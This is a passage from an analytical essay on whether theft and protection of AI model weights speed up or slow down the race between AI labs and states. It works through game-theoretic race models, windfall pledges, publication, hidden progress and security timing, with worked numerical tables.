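The model doesn't include theft, but its formula implies that the timing of a theft matters. If everyone expects a theft after the race to raise the loser's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 doubles its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. (If copying also lowers the winner's payoff F, only the ratio of F to the loser's payoff L matters.) A theft during the race instead narrows the leader's advantage. If it cuts that advantage from 0.2 to 0.05 and the loser's payoff stays at 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The formula also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, but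 a thief could run its copy with fewer.

### A promise to share the prize

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Bova and colleagues added this promise to a model of the AI race, so that the winner donates part of the prize to good causes, which winners and losers both value to some extent.

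Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2, e is 0.5, the teams have pledged half of the prize, and each team values a donated dollar at 80 cents. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0.9 with the pledge and the loser gets 0.65, so losing is much less bad relative to winning. The pledge raises the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.72, the winner's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.65, and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.47. The winner gains despite giving up part of the prize because a disaster is much less likely.

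Teams that don't yet know who is ahead may agree to pledge to donate all their winnings, since no team would then gain by taking risks to win. Two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2, would accept this if a donated dollar were worth at least 58 cents to them. Five teams would accept it at 33 cents, because without the pledge a five-team race is more dangerous than a two-team race.

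A promise to share the gains is hard to make binding. Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only if every team signs, and they mention the worry that a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to pay. In the formula, an expected theft after the race has the same effect as a pledge, and nobody has to enforce it. But the thief keeps what it takes, so the other losers get nothing. The thief also ends up with a powerful AI of its own, a second source of danger that a donation of money would not create.

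### How fast do labs go when they share the danger?

The teams in this race choose their precautions only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs that choose how fast to go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

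Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its AI when it reaches each level of capability. It is also exposed to the remaining danger for longer, but in Gan's main example the extra knowledge matters more.

Each lab has a business that it keeps unless there is a catastrophe, and one lab also wins a prize, such as commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the example, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's business.

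Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, which makes the chance of a catastrophe 1 − exp(−H). The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls if every lab delays by another month. A 75% chance of a catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39. If V is 8.25%, a month's delay lowers H by 0.0825 and the chance of a catastrophe to about 73%. V falls as labs slow down, so they slow only until another month's delay is no longer worthwhile.

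A month's delay costs a lab much more when it acts alone. If three labs each have a business worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, each lab's stake is worth 2 before anyone wins. Arriving a month before the others raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of its stake. Arriving sooner also saves 0.25% of the stake through discounting, so a month's delay costs the lab 2.75% in total.

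In return, the delay makes only one of the three labs safer, so it removes only a third of V. The lab accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V has to be at least 8.25%. With N labs, a monthly discount rate of r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's total value, and odds that improve at a rate κ for each month of head start, racing labs stop slowing down when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

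Here N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one half. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, nobody's chance of the prize changes and every lab benefits from the whole reduction in danger. The labs together would then slow down until

V = r

or 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
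|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The tiny share under the common rule is still enough to complete the takeoff because each lab's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than its entire supply at the start.

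The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The model then produces the other rows. It can't be fitted this way to a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, or to a chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 12%.

Labs race because of the contest for the prize and because each lab counts only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes only 39%, because each cause strengthens the other. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, so the importance of the contest depends on how dangerous AI is.

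A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Extra precautions are also partly offset by more spending on capability. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by spending 75% on capability, and the risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed.

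The labs in this model choose one pace for the whole period and can't adjust it if a rival pulls ahead. They also ignore their income from customers along the way, and in the model the danger ends with the takeoff. The common rule maximises the labs' joint value, which excludes the public's gains from faster progress and its losses in a catastrophe.

### Sharing the prize and sharing the research

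The labs in Gan's model don't steal from each other, but the model suggests what they would do if they expected the prize to leak. If half the prize eventually spread evenly among the three labs, that half would become part of every lab's ordinary business. The share π that depends on winning would fall from one half to one quarter, and the racing threshold from 8.25% to 4.5%. Gan calculates results for a π of one quarter, with κ unchanged, though applying them to a leak is an inference. In that calculation, the labs spend about 8% of their computing power on capability, the takeoff lasts about 29 months and the risk is 49%. If the leaked half went to customers or foreign companies instead, π would be one third and the threshold 5.75%, so the labs would slow down less.

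Gan does consider labs that share their research as they go. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead. A lab that works faster then brings forward every lab's arrival and adds to the danger at every lab. Because it takes all of that danger into account and gains no lead, it slows down until V equals r, as it would under the common rule, even though nobody has imposed one.

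Labs in Gan's model slow down because publication makes each of them take the whole danger into account. Research also slows in Reinganum's 1982 race, but the reason there is that free copying lets a firm profit from a rival's success.

Gan lists three reasons why publication would fall short in practice. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until then, a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, may read the findings and not slow down at all.

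### Why theft is not like publication

Theft is usually one-way. The next table applies Gan's reasoning to three otherwise evenly matched labs, one of which immediately steals another's findings. Gan doesn't consider this case, so the middle row is an inference. It assumes that each month of progress by the victim also moves the thief forward a month.

| Who gets a lab's findings at once | Gain from arriving a month earlier, as a share of the lab's stake | Share of the added danger that the lab counts | V needed to accept a month's delay |
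|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.75% | One third | 8.25% |
| One rival, by theft | 1.5% | Two thirds | 2.25% |
| Both rivals, by publication | 0.25% | All | 0.25% |

The victim has much less reason to hurry, because working faster now improves its odds only against the third lab and creates danger at both its own lab and the thief's. But nobody copies the thief or the third lab, so both still need a V of 8.25% to accept a delay, and the theft slows only the victim. All three would slow to the common pace only if each copied both of the others.

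Theft also takes time to close a gap. Suppose it always lets a rival match a lab's progress four months later, roughly the recent gap between the best open-weight and closed models. Under Gan's formula, a four-month lead over two level rivals gives a 40% chance of winning the prize. Theft would keep a lab's chance from rising above 40%, but the first month of lead would add as much to that chance as it would without theft. Labs that are nearly level would therefore have almost the same reason to speed up. Late theft would make more difference to a lab that wants to slow down. If it could always steal its way back to within four months of its rivals, its chance of the prize would never fall below 27%, compared with 33% if it kept pace.

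A lab that steals a rival's technology may also be less prepared for it. In Gan's example, each month of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of AI ability by about 8%. A lab that reached a level six months sooner through theft would therefore face about 1.7 times as much danger at that level, unless it also stole the safety research.

### Why rivals who both want to stop may keep going

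*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other as the race goes on. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, and ends when both firms have stopped.

Suppose that a firm's profit grows by 50% a year from its own progress and shrinks by 25% a year from its rival's. The danger starts at 10% a year and grows by 40% a year. (All rates are continuous.) A firm gains by continuing, even if its rival has stopped, until the danger reaches 50% a year, after 4.0 years. After that, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too.

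If firms can see each other stop, neither continues past 4.0 years, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and have no more reason to continue. But both would be better off stopping after 2.3 years, when the danger reaches 25%, because progress by both firms together raises each firm's profit by only 25% a year.

Slow news can prevent this coordination. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a disaster would occur after one year on average if the firms kept going. The discount rate is 10% a year and the effects on profit are the same as before. All values in the table are in years of current profit.

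| Average time before the rival learns that a firm has stopped | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| It learns at once | 10 |
| 1 year | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 1.9 |
| 15 years | 1.2 |
| It never learns | 0.7 |

Racing until a disaster strikes is worth 1.2, while stopping together would be worth 10. If the news takes more than 15 years on average to travel, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. If the news travels faster, both firms eventually stop, but each still prefers the other to stop first, so they may race for too long. The faster the news travels, the smaller this overshoot.

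Doubts about the rival are more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop, and news takes two years to arrive on average. With the same figures, both firms always race to disaster if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race forever. If each puts the chance at 50%, two firms that are both rational have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

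Faster news that a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop together, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If there is a 10% chance that a firm's rival is rational, the firms can stop together when the news takes 24 months to arrive, but not when it takes 15. But when it takes less than about 10 months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first, and a race between two rational firms no longer has to end in disaster.

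Fudenberg and Koh don't model theft, but their assumptions imply some of its effects. If each firm could copy the other instantly, neither could gain more than the 25% a year that progress brings to both, so they would stop after 2.3 years instead of 4.0. If only one firm could copy, its victim would have a reason to stop at 2.3 years, but the thief could still gain by continuing alone until 4.0. As in Gan's model, one-way theft weakens only the victim's motive to continue. Even without stealing anything, spies might report whether a rival has really stopped, so firms would learn this sooner.

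In the basic model, a stolen copy adds no danger because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that the result could change if a close second firm added to the danger. A firm that stopped would then make the race safer for its rival, which might be emboldened to continue for longer. Under the same assumption, a theft that brought a second firm close to the frontier would directly raise the danger.

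### Why hidden progress makes a slowdown hard to keep

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, including pausing and restarting, while safety research advances steadily. A disaster is possible only when the most capable AI is ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping AI capability equal to the level of safety.

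If a firm that chooses safety advances at half of full speed, racing adds half a year of full-speed progress every year. A firm's profit grows at rate α from its own full-speed progress and shrinks at rate β from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, the extra progress raises each firm's profit by 0.5 a year if both race, and by 1 a year for a firm that races alone.

These two figures are also the thresholds for the danger of racing, measured as an equivalent constant rate per year. If the danger is below 0.5, both firms prefer racing to pacing, and a lasting slowdown is impossible. If it is above 1, even a firm that gets ahead is worse off racing, and only pacing can last. If it is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather pace, but either outcome can last because a firm that slows down alone just gives up its lead. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience make pacing more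 likely.

In this middle range, the threat of a renewed race can sustain a slowdown, but only if firms notice when a rival breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's newest AI stays hidden until release, and earns nothing and endangers nobody before then. A firm can race secretly during the delay before release and build a lead that its rival can never close. With the figures above, a discount rate of 3 a year and a constant danger of 0.9 a year whenever AI is ahead of safety, pacing is worth 0.40 to a firm. Racing is worth 0.345 if the rival responds at once, but up to 0.417 if the firm can race in secret for a very long time. Their formula implies that the slowdown survives delays of up to about 7 months, or only about 1 month if the danger is 0.6 a year.

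Copying could reduce this temptation. If a rival could copy every model as soon as it came out, for example by perfect distillation, the firm that broke the slowdown would never profit from its secret lead. It would get 0.345 however long it hid its progress, so it would do better to keep pacing. This is an inference that assumes instant copying. If copying took months, the firm would profit from its lead in the meantime.

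Theft of internal models works differently because it can be secret. A firm that steals its rival's unreleased AI knows how far the rival has got, and can secretly combine the stolen work with its own research. The rival sees neither the theft nor the thief's new lead. Theft can therefore make cheating on a slowdown harder for the victim and easier for the thief.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. This would shorten the time that progress stays hidden without giving rivals the technology. Both firms would have to do it, because a slowdown fails even if only one of them can cheat unseen.

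## Would better protection of AI model weights speed up the race or slow it down?

The models so far treat the risk of theft as fixed. In practice, a developer can lower it by guarding its weights better, and a government can help. Most people who argue that better protection would speed up the race have done so on internet forums. AI companies and policy writers mostly argue that it would allow more time for safety work.

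### Does security make winning worth more?

The Effective Altruism Forum post described in the first section argues that secure weights make winning more valuable and losing worse. Jordan adds that security doesn't have to be perfect to have this effect, because each improvement reduces the number of parties that could steal the model and share the winner's profit or power.

Some security improvements would matter much more than others. Suppose that everyone who has a copy of the model shares a prize of 100 equally. With ten thieves, the winner keeps about 9. Security that stops nine of them, perhaps criminals and small companies, raises the winner's share to 50. Stopping the last one, a hostile government, raises it to 100, which is a larger gain than stopping the other nine. Jordan leaves out the danger that thieves will misuse a model, but says that the case for security is much stronger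 for anyone who worries mainly about that.

This argument depends on how much theft developers expect, because they decide how much to spend on getting ahead before any theft happens. Reinganum's race and the two-rival example both support it, but the behaviour of investors fits it less well. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that a party would be less tempted to sprint toward AGI if its opponents could catch up almost immediately. Another replied that companies build their models mainly for commercial reasons and that the risk of theft does not deter them much. The growth in spending supports the reply, at least for companies. If the reply is right, removing the threat of theft will encourage little extra investment.

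The argument also does not cover a party that is already ahead. In the hospital example, such a party used its lead faster when it expected a theft.

### Can theft reassure a rival?

The commenter who wrote about sprinting thought theft had a second, larger benefit because it lets rivals check each other's abilities. Suppose two countries are equally matched, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is substantially ahead. If being behind would be disastrous, each spends more to be safe. Each then sees the other spending more and becomes more afraid. A country that can steal its rival's model finds out it isn't behind. The commenter compared this to knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has.

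Uncertainty about a rival has encouraged haste before. According to Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations. These showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. Trager thinks the government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Trager also cites research in which a party that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk.

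This argument is about actual theft and applies to both spending and testing, but the economic models only partly support it. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster news about a rival can make it easier or harder for rivals to stop together. In the newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) still concludes from their work that a slowdown would need ways to share and verify information about each company's progress.

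Theft is a poor way for rivals to learn about each other's progress. As another commenter pointed out, a country can use a stolen model to build a better one, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give it any. The victim learns nothing about the thief's progress and, if it discovers the theft, has a new reason to worry. A developer could instead let its rivals query its model, but they couldn't be sure that it was the developer's best one.

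Outside evaluators working inside the company might do better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These evaluators could report on a developer's progress without copying its weights, though a rival government might not believe them.

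### How much time does a lead leave for safety?

Supporters of better security reply that security determines how much of a lead is left for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to two years would give a country a reasonable margin to make its AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would give it none.

Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2026. It said that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate. It thought tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its position.

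ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely. They follow through distillation, published research, gossip and smuggled chips as well as theft, so better protection of weights would add only part of that difference to the American lead.

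This reply is about how long to test, and it applies to theft that narrows the lead. It assumes that the leader would use a longer lead to work on safety. One LessWrong commenter doubted this and expected every likely developer to advance about as fast as it could.

At least one developer has now held back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An American company therefore gains little time by protecting its weights from China if its nearest rival is another American company that is two months behind and got there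 through its own research.

Security can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release. ChinaTalk reasons that if copying is worth about six months to Chinese developers, delaying American releases by an extra six months would deprive them of new models to learn from for about as long. The gap between American and Chinese developers might hardly change. But this works only if Chinese developers can't steal the unreleased models.

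Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, draws a different lesson from leakage. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and Abiri argues that countries should not give up safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. The argument makes sense unless a short lead can bring a lasting gain.

### When does the protection arrive?

Tightening security after a theft may be worse than having no security. One LessWrong commenter described a scenario in which an AI company with weak security builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research, perhaps tenfold, and China steals it immediately. The American government then locks the company down so that nobody can steal its next model, but China is already using the stolen one to speed up its own research. The United States therefore races to build AI far smarter than people. If the company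 had been secure from the start, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger negotiating position.

The effect of security depends on when it applies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of no disaster is Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's advantage and e is the gap in payoffs between winning and losing. Security during the race raises this chance by preserving Δ, while security for the finished AI lowers it by increasing e.

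Suppose the leader starts with an advantage of 0.2 and the winner gets 1. A theft during the race cuts the advantage to 0.05, and a theft afterwards gives the loser 0.5 instead of nothing.

| When rivals can steal | Leader's advantage Δ | Gap in payoffs e | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the race | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Never | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| During the race and after it | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10% |
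| Only during the race, because security arrives late | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |

Better security would make the leader less careful if rivals could steal only the finished AI, in line with the argument that security speeds up the race. But a thief who can steal the finished AI could probably have stolen earlier versions too. Compared with a race in which rivals can steal the AI at any time, complete security doubles the chance of avoiding a disaster, while security that starts only late in development halves it.

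With these payoffs, complete security makes the race safer only if theft would otherwise erase more than half of the leader's advantage. ChinaTalk's estimate that copying of every kind halves the American lead is close to that threshold, though months of lead are only a rough stand-in for Δ.

Early protection looks unlikely. AI Lab Watch judged that AI companies were not planning to secure models that would make their staff ten times as fast. It doubted Anthropic's claim that it ultimately plans to protect its weights from governments. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, by a member of the research organisation Apollo Research, estimated that leading companies were at least several years from security that could stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

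Strict security also slows research. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, researchers would have to wait for approvals, and fewer of them could work with the newest models, which might slow safety research more than other research. Aschenbrenner expected much greater disruption if a government imposed such measures suddenly.

A developer that left security until late might therefore have to pause to catch up. The commenter who described the late lockdown doubted that this would happen, and thought such a pause might come too early to be most useful. Anthropic's delay is a small example of a pause partly for security, although Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

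The multistage race model supports the worry about late protection. In it, the two firms work hardest once a theft has made them level and the winner can again expect to keep everything.

### What if the thief has a model that does research?

Aschenbrenner was most worried about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because even a country far behind could use it to start improving its own AI immediately. In a LessWrong commenter's example, the leader has a model that can automate 90% of AI research and needs two more steps to reach superintelligence, each taking 4 months at full speed. A rival has stolen the model, and the leader knows this. The rival has a fifth of the computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. Without the theft, the rival would have needed about 18 months to build a model as good as the stolen one.

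If everyone knew these figures, the leader would have little reason to hurry, because it would finish after 8 months and the thief after 40. Even if the leader spent half its computing power on safety and took 16 months, it would still finish two years ahead.

But neither side knows the figures. The leader is 80% confident that each of its own steps will take between 2 and 8 months, and that each of the thief's will take between 5 and 80. If it errs by the same factor in both steps, it will need 4 to 16 months and the thief 10 to 160. These ranges overlap, so the thief might win. Without the theft, the rival would first need another 12 to 24 months. Even at the fast end of both ranges it would need 22 months, longer than the leader expects to take. (The commenter counted only one of the thief's two steps, and so got 5 months instead of 10 and 17 instead of 22.)

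The next table converts these ranges into probabilities, assuming that the estimate of each side is as likely to be too high by any given factor as too low by that factor, and that the two errors are independent.

| Leader's pace | Leader's expected time (months) | Chance the rival finishes first, after a theft | Chance the rival finishes first, without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 8 | 9% | Under 1% |
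| Half speed | 16 | 22% | 5% |
| One-third speed | 24 | 34% | 13% |

Slowing to half speed adds 13 percentage points to the leader's risk of losing after a theft, but only about 5 without one. The theft also encourages the thief, which is surer of its own speed than of the leader's and would give itself the same 9% chance of winning against a leader at full speed. That might be enough to bring a country that had given up back into the race.

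Better information about the thief's speed would help the leader almost as much as preventing the theft. If the leader could judge that speed as accurately as its own, its risk of losing would fall from 9% to 2% at full speed and from 22% to 12% at half speed. The argument for letting rivals check on each other is therefore partly right, but the theft gives the leader no information about the thief.

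These risk estimates may be too high. If a step that is hard for the leader is also hard for the thief, the leader's extra computing power is more likely to keep it ahead. Chips are also much harder to copy than weights. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

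However, extra computing power may be worth less than the LessWrong example assumes. In that example, a fivefold advantage is worth 32 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years.

The example concerns an actual theft and how it affects the speed at which the leader uses its lead and the time it spends testing. Harris and Vickers's race models support the example because effort in them rises as the gap narrows. The leader must also discover the theft for the effect to occur.

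### When the rivals are states

The commenter thought this pressure would be much weaker between companies than between countries. A chief executive would much rather beat a rival than lose, but a government might fear that losing would threaten its nuclear deterrent and its political system.

Governments may also care less about how much they gain from AI than about gaining more than their rivals. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

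Suppose the winner and the loser of the two-rival race again share a prize of 1, but each country now values only the difference between its share and its rival's. If the winner takes everything, it scores 1 and the loser scores −1. If a theft splits the prize equally, both score 0.

| Loser's share of the prize | Success rate if each values its own share | Success rate if each values only the difference |
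|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |

With secure weights, countries that care only about being ahead work almost twice as hard as countries that care about their own gains. A race between two countries that care only about being ahead is worth −0.32 to each, so both would prefer that nobody raced. If they expect theft to split the prize equally, they do no research. Expected theft therefore slows their race more than it slows a race between countries that care about their own gains, and better security speeds it up more.

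A leader that wants relative power also has more reason to use its lead quickly. A company may keep some of its customers after its model leaks, but a country that valued only its superiority loses the whole benefit once its rival has the same model. The country may have time to use its lead before then, since Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new military capability within weeks of getting it.

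The AI race may also have no finishing line. According to an article in Lawfare, a bigger lead might bring ever bigger military or economic payoffs. A country already ahead would then keep gaining by extending its lead, whereas the leaders in Doraszelski's simulations often ease off.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the United States to slow down while protecting its lead through chip controls and better security. The New Indian Express sees a tension between these aims, citing a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, this stops when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Securing model weights would presumably work like chip controls, making it harder for the laggard to catch up without making it less eager to try.

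Washington could also try to reduce the danger by sharing knowledge openly. The labs in Gan's model slow down when all of them publish their findings, but a country that cares only about being ahead has little reason to publish. It might still share safety research that doesn't help its rival build more capable AI.
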